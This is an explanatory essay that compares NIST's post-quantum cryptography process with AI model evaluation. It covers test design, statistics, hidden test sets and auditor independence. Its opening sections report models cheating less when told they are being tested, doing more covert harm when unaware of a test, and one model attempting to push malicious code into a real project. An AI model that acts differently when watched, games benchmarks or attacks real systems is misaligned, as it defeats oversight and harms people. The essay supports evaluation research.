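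A few experiments have directly changed models' awareness that they are being tested. In one environment, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark that measured behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2025) reported an effect in the same direction from work at Apollo Research. Models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when researchers added it. If this holds generally, a test that models recognise will make them look safer than they are.

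A model can also behave badly when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if a model says it believes nothing is real.

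XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. The cause matters for safety because better training should also improve behaviour in real use, while awareness of the test might improve only the test results.

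*AI Testing Should Account for …* (Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should use game theory to examine the design of their evaluations. Cryptographers already imagine a game between an attacker and a key holder, but in an AI evaluation the model being tested may be one of the players.

### One model in different harnesses

Scores can also differ when nobody cheats and every question is sound. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Their scores on the benchmark Terminal-Bench differed by 5.1 percentage points. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

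Both scores are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company buying the public version needs the Fable score. An official who wants to know what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards needs the Mythos score.

Letting several copies of a model work together changes results too. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic reported 83.73% for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent version. Both scores had been 0.24 points higher before an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked three single-agent answers wrong without rerunning them, but for the multi-agent version it blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems, and eight answers were still correct. Marking all 11 wrong instead would have lowered the multi-agent score by nearly 0.9 points.

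El Filali and Bedar warn that even the treatment of the symbol marking the start of a prompt can change performance greatly. Independent testers also change their methods. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, and uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

### What 300 clean trials can establish

Testers can reduce one source of error, chance, by running more trials. Suppose they draw 300 tasks at random from a large pool and a model fails none of them. If its true failure rate on the pool is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

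(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a model completes about 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because with any higher failure rate they would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. A model that fails 1% of the time will still fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. To support the kind of claim Apollo Research had in mind, less than one failure in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

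The trials must also be independent. If testers ask 60 questions five times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, they have only 60 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 4.9%.

None of this applies to an adversary who searches for failures. The 1% is an average over the pool, and an attacker does not choose tasks at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in a million. Three hundred random prompts would miss the problem 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who found the prompt could use it repeatedly. Similarly, the weak keys in the LEDAcrypt cryptosystem were so rare that a sample of 300 keys would almost certainly have contained none. Cryptanalysts found the weakness by studying how the algorithm worked.

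Repeated attempts help an attacker even without a clever search. Gray Swan estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse have a 1.4% chance of failing on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A persistent attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance of success, but some models may resist every variation of the same idea, which lowers it.

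Gal explains that a search for failures gives a minimum estimate of the worst-case harm a malicious user could cause. In his example, a cooking assistant at first answers two safety questions safely. After a tester changes the wording around the questions, it answers one dangerously and eventually both. Each dangerous answer raises the minimum, but the true figure may always be higher. Random testing instead puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, which can be below 1% even for a model that fails every time against a determined attacker.

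The bound also applies only to situations in the pool. Real use may involve longer tasks, different tools or teams of agents, and the model may not treat the situation as a test. In peralice's experiment, thousands more runs with the added sentence would have measured the 7% rate more precisely without revealing that the rate was 34% when the sentence was absent.

### Breaking a cipher and defeating a test

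Researchers who attacked the candidate algorithms in NIST's competition shared an idea of what counted as a successful attack, could roughly measure the computing resources an attack needed, and could usually check one another's work. AI testers have some of this.

| | Breaking a cipher | Defeating an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An attack that costs less than the required minimum | No common threshold |
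| Cost | Operations or gates, with disputes about memory | Breaks per attempt in some misuse tests, and no standard unit for contamination or cheating |
| Checking | Run the attack on a new key, or examine the estimate | Often requires private questions, access to the model or expert judgement |
| Reward | Recognition for publishing a break | Prizes for breaking a model's safeguards, but less for showing that a test is faulty |
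| Response of the thing tested | None | The model may recognise the test and behave differently |

Published rates are hard to compare because they lack a common threshold. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, and contrasts this with a NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of logs and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. NIST's figure is a share of all the records it examined, while the other two are shares of successes. The audits also covered different models, so readers can't tell from the rates alone how much of the hundredfold difference between Kouremetis's figure and NIST's comes from the models and how much from the counting.

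SWE-bench Verified also had no retirement rule comparable to the minimum security level in NIST's call. OpenAI had to decide for itself how many faulty problems and how much contamination would justify retiring it, and other developers could keep reporting scores.

Gray Swan's public attack competitions offer the closest thing to a measure of how much effort an attack takes. Its tracker counts 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. But this rate depends on who is attacking, whereas a cryptanalyst's gate count describes the attack itself, whoever runs it. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything, so the average may be a poor guide to what an expert could do.

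Checking someone else's finding can also be difficult. Anyone can confirm that a SWE-bench problem never mentions the function name its tests require, but confirming OpenAI's figure of 59.4% would take at least 828 expert reviews, six for each of the 138 problems. Gray Swan publishes its data but keeps its questions private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests exactly. In the Mythos 5 case, AISI could reproduce the behaviour in simulation, but that did not settle why newer models behaved better.

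Rewards exist mainly for attacking models, not for finding flaws in evaluations. Gray Swan has paid participants more than $1 million in prizes for breaking safeguards. Showing that an evaluation is wrong may make a developer's best result look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic corrected or abandoned their own published scores, but a standard could not count on every developer to do so. Outside testers have commercial interests too. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

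Gal recommends that the person who designs a safety metric should not also attack the system. Someone doing both might avoid attacks that would expose the metric's flaws, or tailor attacks so closely to the test questions that the result no longer reflects real risk. NIST's process had much of this separation, since NIST wrote the criteria and outsiders carried out most of the attacks. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, after finding unintended solutions on BrowseComp, argued that evaluation integrity is "an ongoing adversarial problem".

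Findings about AI evaluations also go out of date, unlike breaks of cryptographic schemes. Castryck and Decru's attack will always work on the version of SIKE they attacked. In a November 2026 post, peralice argued that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested. Four days later, Fable 5.2 became the first model peralice had seen behave differently.

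## Publishing algorithms and hiding test questions

NIST published all of its candidates in full, with specifications and working programs, so anyone could attack them. Cryptographers try to design algorithms whose security does not depend on hiding how they work. Publishing the candidates would have been reckless if their security had depended on such secrecy.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

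The owner of a stolen key can generate another in a fraction of a second, but a design is built into millions of devices, and anyone who buys one can take it apart. A designer who publishes therefore gives up little, and gains the help of strangers who may find a flaw before an enemy does. Guess Again, the candidate broken with eight lines of Python, might have gone unbroken for years inside a closed product. Publishing an algorithm only helps, though, if someone competent examines it.

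### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST also had a reputation to repair. In 2006 it published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers need to make keys. The standard included an algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number. At each step it multiplies *Q* by that number to get its output, and *P* by the same number to get its next secret number.

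Somebody may have chosen the points so that *P* = *dQ* for a number *d* that only they know. They could then multiply an output by *d* to get the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but they could try all 65,536 possibilities. Anyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find *d*, so only whoever created the weakness can exploit it.

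In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein lists the warnings NIST received. An attack published in March 2006, three months before the final standard, showed that the output was not properly random. In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers showed that the algorithm could contain a backdoor. Between 2008 and 2013, NIST nevertheless approved 73 products that used it. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to switch to the algorithm. NIST removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

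The Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm was always public, but the method used to choose its two elliptic-curve points was secret. NIST kept the algorithm despite public evidence against it.

In 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed what had gone wrong. Experts working for the committee described weaknesses in the procedures that had let the algorithm into the standard. The committee wrote that it "strongly encourages" NIST to develop standards through open competitions, "where appropriate". In a competition, outside teams write the algorithms, and rivals have a reason to question any constant a team cannot explain.

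But a public call for designs in the 1970s did not stop the NSA from influencing the Data Encryption Standard. According to a formerly secret NSA history that Bernstein quotes, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

### The unexplained seeds

Another unexplained choice caused suspicion for even longer. The NSA supplied the elliptic curves for a US signature standard adopted in 2000. One coefficient of each curve comes from hashing a long number called a seed. The designer therefore can't choose the coefficient directly, but can try many seeds and keep one that gives a useful curve. If the NSA had known a secret attack that worked on one curve in a million, it could have found a vulnerable curve after about a million tries. That curve's seed would have looked as random as any other, and the NSA did not explain where its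 seeds came from.

The answer emerged only in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had worked it out in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

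This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because taking seeds from such a generator leaves far less room to search for a special one. If the NSA had published the generator and its starting value in 2000, anyone could have checked the seeds then.

### The NSA's role in the post-quantum process

Bernstein complains that NIST repeated part of this mistake. He says that before 2020 NIST did not acknowledge the NSA's involvement in the post-quantum process. In July 2020 he criticised NIST's lack of transparency. NIST replied in September that the NSA's feedback "did not change any of our decisions", and a month later a NIST official said, "We operate transparently." Bernstein began filing requests for records and sued NIST in August 2022. NIST then reported that a search had found roughly 514,000 potentially relevant records, some or many of them duplicates.

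Bernstein suspects that the NSA can break some algorithms that nobody has publicly broken, and asks whether it steered NIST towards them. NIST might also choose one on its own by picking the fastest unbroken candidate. If stronger algorithms are slower, that candidate will be barely strong enough to resist public attacks, and the NSA's attacks might be slightly better. Bernstein adds that he hopes reality is not so simple.

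The talk contains no direct evidence that the NSA influenced the selection. The agency also said in 2021 that it intended to protect US national security systems with a subset of the algorithms NIST selected, so a weakness that other countries could find would endanger those systems. This argument would not rule out a weakness that only its creator could use, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. But such a weakness would be harder to build into ML-KEM, which derives its large table of public numbers from a fresh random seed for every key pair and so has no fixed *P* and *Q* whose origin needs explaining.

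NIST's assurance about its own decisions is harder to check than the algorithms. Outsiders could test every candidate themselves, but they needed access to records to learn what the NSA had told NIST.

### Why AI testers hide their questions

NIST could publish ML-KEM without weakening it, but publishing an AI test can ruin the test because developers can train on the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Such leaks can be unintentional, as they were with SWE-bench Verified.

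Some questions would also be dangerous to publish. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes prompts about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. A detailed question about a weapon may give useful hints, and a scoring guide that lists the elements of a correct answer may give more.

Testers therefore use hidden test sets, which are questions withheld from developers and the public. In Kerckhoffs's terms, these questions are the key. Unlike a key, though, they have to be sent to the developer in readable form if the model runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to store them, but the tester has to trust that promise. If a model's weights are public, testers can avoid this problem by running it on their own machines.

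Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from trying repeatedly and reporting the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and published the top score. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the best score would have been about two points too high by luck.

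### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST now runs tests with hidden data itself. It announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a voluntary programme in which developers compare their models on "blind data" that NIST sequesters to reduce contamination. The first of its four phases has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST planned to accept very few additional tests and models while it worked out its procedures. AITE aims to speed up innovation, so it measures how well models perform useful tasks and does not certify that they are safe. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) also describes a programme that grades performance in selected areas.

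In the post-quantum process, NIST published the candidates and outsiders did most of the testing. But in AITE, NIST holds the data, and outsiders have to trust that it and its data providers labelled the images correctly and chose representative ones. Outsiders cannot inspect the test items as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, where engineers read 138 problems and found serious faults in 82. OpenAI could publish examples of those faults, and readers could look up the problems and judge for themselves.

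### Secret questions for a secret model

Testers and developers can also keep secrets from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that before 2026, either the tester had to risk handing over the questions or the developer had to risk handing over the model's weights. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot that avoided both.

The method uses a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses secret numbers stored in it at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use. If the two match, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the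 test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

A 2024 trial by Anthropic and AISI involved no real secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The trial ran GPT-2, an old public model, on questions from a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The non-profit AVERI used AILuminate questions that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content.

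The protection was weaker than the term "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, write that an enclave's contents stay secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. AVERI accepted this arrangement knowing that some of Google's code was proprietary, so it could not inspect everything that handled the questions.

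Flash Lite is also a small model that ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Even a perfect enclave would only keep the questions from leaking, and evaluators would still need another way to tell whether the questions were good.

### Secret criteria

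In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. For models above a threshold that is also classified, the government asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the models go to the first "trusted partners".

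There are reasons for some of this secrecy. A cyber test may contain working attacks, and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The centres would be less independent of the government, since they already work for the agencies whose judgements they would check.

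Outsiders have struggled to learn even the general rules. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bernstein also had to sue for records, but by then he already had the criteria and every candidate algorithm.

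### Who chooses the tester

Cryptographers could attack a rival's candidate without permission, and a successful attack brought them credit. An AI developer controls access to its unreleased models, so it can test them itself or choose who does. Testers who depend on that developer for future work have a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors are especially likely to depend on the companies they test. It proposes paying assessors from a separate fund and setting rules for the profession.

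Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo published in September, goes further. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would

- oversee AI auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards;
- pay for audits with fees from developers who opt in; and
- assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers no longer choose their own.

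The memo compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board oversees the firms that check public companies' accounts. Those companies still hire their own auditors, so the clearinghouse would be stricter on this point. The memo overstates the problem in saying that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on developers' own tests or on vendors they select. AISI is a government body, and researchers such as Kouremetis test released models without being hired by the developer. But outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

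The opt-in fee is a weak point because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless a law or its customers require an audit. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, yet it puts the clearinghouse under direct government oversight.

Other objections apply to outside assessment in general. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. An independent auditor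 using an invalid test would still get the wrong answer, and accreditation might make people trust that answer more.

Developers prefer a more limited role for outsiders. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". Auditors have interests too. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, calls for rules for auditors under a White House accord on AI, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

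### Public methods and private questions

Testers can publish a good deal without giving away the questions, but current programmes differ widely in how much they publish.

| Process | Public | Withheld | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's post-quantum process | Criteria, candidates and known attacks | Some internal discussions | Why NIST dropped some unbroken candidates |
| AILuminate | Definitions of 12 hazards and some practice questions | Hidden questions | Whether the hidden questions are sound |
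| AITE | Subjects of the first tasks | Test data | Whether the data are correct and representative |
| US cyber benchmark | Its purpose and what follows from a designation | Tests and threshold | Whether a designation was justified |

Publishing practice questions, as AILuminate does, partly solves the problem of faulty hidden ones. Suppose 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, chosen at random, had been published and the rest hidden. The 50 would have included about eight of the 82 that OpenAI later found faulty, and the chance of including none would have been less than one in 10,000. Reviewers could therefore have discovered that the test had a serious problem without seeing most of it. Practice questions can also reveal contamination, because a model that does much better on them than on the hidden ones has probably trained on them. Both checks work only if the public questions are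 a fair sample, and outsiders would have to trust the tester about that.

Replacing the questions is also harder than replacing a key. One random 128-bit key is as good as another, but experts have to write new test questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. If a tester changes the questions every year, a model's score may rise because the test became easier, but each time the tester reuses them, they could leak.

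There is much less reason to keep the rest of the method secret. Outsiders need the harness, the scoring rules and a definition of what the test measures to judge whether a result means anything, and developers gain less from training on these than on the questions. A published description may still end up in training data and help a model recognise the test. But a method that works only while it is secret has the weakness Kerckhoffs warned about.

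## Choosing algorithms, keeping backups and writing the standard

By early 2022, NIST had more credible candidates than it wanted to standardise. Rainbow had failed, but nobody had broken the other six finalists, and the hash-based alternate SPHINCS+ also looked sound.

### Choosing among unbroken candidates

NIST ranked security first among its criteria, then speed and size, then characteristics such as simplicity and freedom from patents. The three fastest KEMs, Kyber, NTRU and Saber, all use structured lattices, so NIST planned to standardise at most one. Security did little to help it choose among them. Alagic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that NIST was confident in the security of each and that most applications could use any of them.

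Performance didn't decide the choice either. Generating a key took about 11 times as much computation with NTRU as with Kyber. But sending the data often takes more resources than the computation, and NIST estimated that NTRU needed less than 30% more resources than Kyber in total on ordinary processors. Saber's keys and ciphertexts were about 10% smaller than Kyber's.

The security of Kyber, Saber and NTRU depends on slightly different mathematical problems. Kyber hides its private key behind equations with random errors. Saber produces its errors by rounding, and NTRU's public key is one small polynomial divided by another. NIST found Kyber's problem "marginally more convincing", partly because mathematicians had proved more about its relation to other hard lattice problems.

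When NIST announced its selection, it was still finalising agreements with several outside parties whose patents might have discouraged people from using the new standard. If those parties had not signed by the end of 2022, NIST might have switched to NTRU, whose designers had given up their patents in 2007.

NIST had intended to pick either Dilithium or Falcon for signatures, but it chose both and made Dilithium its main recommendation. Dilithium is simpler, so programmers are less likely to make a mistake that exposes the key. Falcon needs more memory and more complicated arithmetic, which may rule it out for smart cards. But a Falcon signature fits into a single internet packet, and some applications would need redesigning to handle Dilithium signatures, which are too large to fit.

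The signature sizes below come from *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) and are for the smallest version of each algorithm. For comparison, a common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes.

| Algorithm | What its security rests on | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber (KEM) | Noisy equations on a structured lattice | Fast, with a detailed security analysis | Patents that NIST had to negotiate over |
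| Dilithium (signatures) | Noisy equations and short vectors on a structured lattice | Simple to implement | 2,420-byte signatures |
| Falcon (signatures) | Short vectors in the type of lattice NTRU uses | 666-byte signatures | Hard to implement safely |
| SPHINCS+ (signatures) | Hash functions | Does not depend on lattices | Slow signing and signatures of at least 7,856 bytes |

### Backups built on other mathematics

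Three of the four algorithms NIST selected depended on structured lattices. Alagic and colleagues thought that a breakthrough against any structured-lattice scheme would probably reduce confidence in all of them. NIST chose SPHINCS+ so that it would still have a usable signature scheme after such a breakthrough.

A hash-based signer publishes fingerprints of secret numbers, then signs by revealing some of the secrets. The message determines which ones, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. To forge a signature on a different message, an attacker would have to work backwards from a fingerprint to a secret. Each set of secrets can safely sign only one or a few messages, so SPHINCS+ arranges a huge number of sets in a tree, which makes its signatures long. Some of the length is there because NIST requires a key to remain safe for 2⁶⁴ signatures, far more than most signers need.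 In April 2026, NIST published draft versions for signers who need fewer, according to its timeline.

The backup, SPHINCS+, should survive a collapse of lattice cryptography. But the lattice standards also use hash functions, for example to expand short seeds into long strings of random-looking numbers, so a serious failure of those functions could damage the main algorithms along with SPHINCS+.

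There was no backup KEM in 2022. NIST kept four candidates for a fourth round, and after SIKE collapsed the remaining three were all based on error-correcting codes. In March 2025 it chose HQC, for reasons set out by Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process*. They compared the smallest versions as follows:

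| Candidate | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) | Key generation (thousands of processor cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIKE | 1,541 | 1,573 | 637 |
| HQC | 2,249 | 4,497 | 105 |
| Classic McEliece | 261,120 | 96 | 114,189 |

HQC and BIKE both occasionally fail to decrypt a valid ciphertext. An attacker who can cause and observe enough failures may learn the private key, so at the 128-bit level failures should occur less than once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. During the fourth round, researchers found that certain weak keys raised BIKE's average failure rate to at least one in 2¹¹⁷, about 2,000 times too high. BIKE's designers changed the decryption method, and a later analysis suggested that making the blocks about 9% larger would solve the problem for typical keys. But BIKE would probably have needed more changes if selected, while estimates of HQC's failure rate had been stable for years. HQC's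 estimate is not fully proven because it assumes that errors in different positions are independent, though its designers supported this assumption with theory and experiments.

Classic McEliece has the longest record of the three, but NIST saw limited demand for it. The International Organization for Standardization was also considering it, and two separate standards might have been incompatible. Bernstein (2025), one of the algorithm's designers, asked NIST in *Classic McEliece* to correct errors in its report. He wrote that its figure of 114,189 for key generation was four times too high, and that Classic McEliece was by far the most efficient option for two of the applications NIST had discussed. Even with his correction, generating a key would take about 270 times as much computation as for HQC. This matters much more for applications that need a new key for every connection than for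 those that use the same key for years.

HQC is more similar to ML-KEM than its separate family name suggests, because both hide a private key in noisy linear equations. In ML-KEM about two-thirds of the equations are slightly wrong, while in HQC most are exact and a few are wrong in unknown places. The best known attacks on HQC guess a set of error-free equations, solve it and try again if the guess was wrong. This method dates from 1962, and most of the improvement in it came more than 30 years ago. Attacks on ML-KEM instead search for short vectors in a lattice. So far no advance in one method has broken the other type of system, but nobody has proved that this will remain true.

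The HQC standard will be FIPS 207 (Robinson, *FIPS 207*, 2025). In March 2025 NIST planned to publish a draft in about a year and a final version in 2027. Its timeline listed no HQC draft as of mid-June 2026.

### The call for more signatures

In September 2022, NIST called for additional signature algorithms, mainly ones that did not use structured lattices. Non-lattice candidates needed a significant performance advantage over SPHINCS+, and lattice candidates had to beat both Dilithium and Falcon in some respect. NIST received 50 submissions by June 2023 and accepted 40. PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) classed seven of these as lattice schemes and ten as multivariate schemes, which rely on systems of equations in many unknowns.

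NIST reduced the field to 14 in October 2024, as Alagic, Bros and colleagues, in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, explained. In May 2026, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) named nine candidates for the third round:

- FAEST, MQOM and SDitH, in which the signer simulates several people checking a secret together and reveals part of the simulation;
- UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, which are multivariate;
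- SQIsign, which uses isogenies;
- HAWK, the only lattice scheme, which Encryption Consulting (2026) reported as withdrawn in July.

FAEST's private key is an AES key, and its public key is a message and its encryption under that key. A signature proves that the signer knows the AES key without revealing it. Forging a signature should therefore require breaking AES or finding a fault in the much newer proof technique. SQIsign depends on less familiar mathematics, but its signatures are only 148 bytes long.

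The four multivariate candidates show why counting algorithms overstates diversity, because all of them are based on UOV, a 1999 design that also led to Rainbow. In early 2025 a researcher published the "wedge attack", which uses the algebra of UOV to help find the hidden inputs that let the signer solve the equations. The attack took three of UOV's four proposed versions below their security targets and reduced the security of the smallest version of MAYO by about 30 bits. A modified form broke most versions of SNOVA. QR-UOV was unaffected because it uses a different number system, and the other teams may be able to repair their schemes by changing number systems too. NIST kept all four candidates because their signatures could be very small.

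In its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST expected the third round to last about two years. In a reply, Mattsson quoted NIST as saying it was unlikely to standardise a multivariate scheme without another round. He welcomed the smaller number of candidates because NIST's proposed 2035 deadline for phasing out the old algorithms was only nine years away.

### From draft to standard

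NIST published drafts of the first three standards in August 2023 and the final versions about a year later. The algorithms had been public since 2017, but the text that defined them was new and contained errors. In the ML-KEM draft, NIST accidentally swapped the row and column positions in the table of public numbers, so a program that followed the draft would have been incompatible with one that followed Kyber. In the ML-DSA draft, NIST left out a check for badly formed signatures. Without that check, somebody could turn one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. NIST corrected both errors in the final versions.

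ML-KEM users can store a short seed and regenerate their keys from it later. Under the draft standard, they could have used the same seed at two security levels by mistake. NIST also added the security level to the key calculation in the final version, so the same seed produces unrelated keys at each level. None of these changes altered the mathematical problems behind the algorithms. NIST (2024) urged administrators to start moving to the new standards as soon as possible.

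Products go through two kinds of conformity test. In the algorithm test, a product receives a set of inputs and must return the outputs that the standard prescribes. An accredited laboratory then examines the whole cryptographic module, such as a chip or software library, under another standard, FIPS 140. The laboratory checks, for example, how the module protects its keys and what it does after an error. Passing both tests shows that a product implements ML-KEM correctly and handles keys according to the rules, but neither checks whether ML-KEM itself can be broken.

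FIPS 140 also allows a further hedge, hybrid key exchange, in which two computers combine a key from ML-KEM with one from an older method. An attacker then has to break both. If someone found an attack on ML-KEM that ran on ordinary computers, the older method would still protect the connection until a large quantum computer existed. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the final transition report by Moody and colleagues confirms a way to validate hybrid key exchange.

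### Why the Falcon standard took longer

Falcon's signer converts a message into a target point and randomly chooses a lattice point near it. The choices must follow a precise bell-shaped distribution, because deviations can gradually reveal the private key. Falcon produces this distribution using floating-point arithmetic, which stores fractions to about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs can therefore follow the same formula and produce different signatures.

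This makes conformity hard to define. In a September 2025 talk, *FIPS 206 Status Update*, Perlner presented NIST's provisional solution. The standard would fix the order of operations and forbid a common shortcut that multiplies and adds with only one rounding. Signatures would have to match NIST's example values exactly. Keys would not have to, because small deviations in generating them have little effect on security, but a laboratory would still check that they had the right mathematical properties. NIST also planned to add fresh randomness to every signature. Otherwise two machines with slightly different rounding might produce different signatures from the same target point, and an attacker who compared them could learn about the private key.

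These problems explain why the draft took so long to write, but not why it was still unpublished months after NIST had finished it. In March 2025 NIST said that the draft would appear "shortly". Kelly (2025), in *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST*, reported that it went for approval on 28 August, and a month later Perlner described it as "basically written, awaiting approval". Mattsson (2025), in *FIPS 206 Status Update*, had to base his comments on Perlner's slides. In May 2026, *So you want to deploy FN-DSA* (2026) described the "initial public draft" as still private. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a web page last updated in June 2026, still listed the standard as in development, and in August Prest (2026), in *Falcon without floating-point*, called it the "future FIPS-206". *NIST Narrows the Field* projected a draft in late 2026 and a final version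 in 2027.

AI testers have a similar problem reproducing exact answers. Language models also use floating-point arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can change which word a model chooses next and therefore the rest of its answer. A standard could require two laboratories' scoring scripts to give identical results on the same answers, but it would have to allow some variation in the answers themselves.

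### Backups for an AI evaluation

If ML-KEM fails, its users can switch to HQC. An AI evaluation produces a judgement about a model, so its backup would be another kind of evidence that is still informative if the main test turns out to be misleading.

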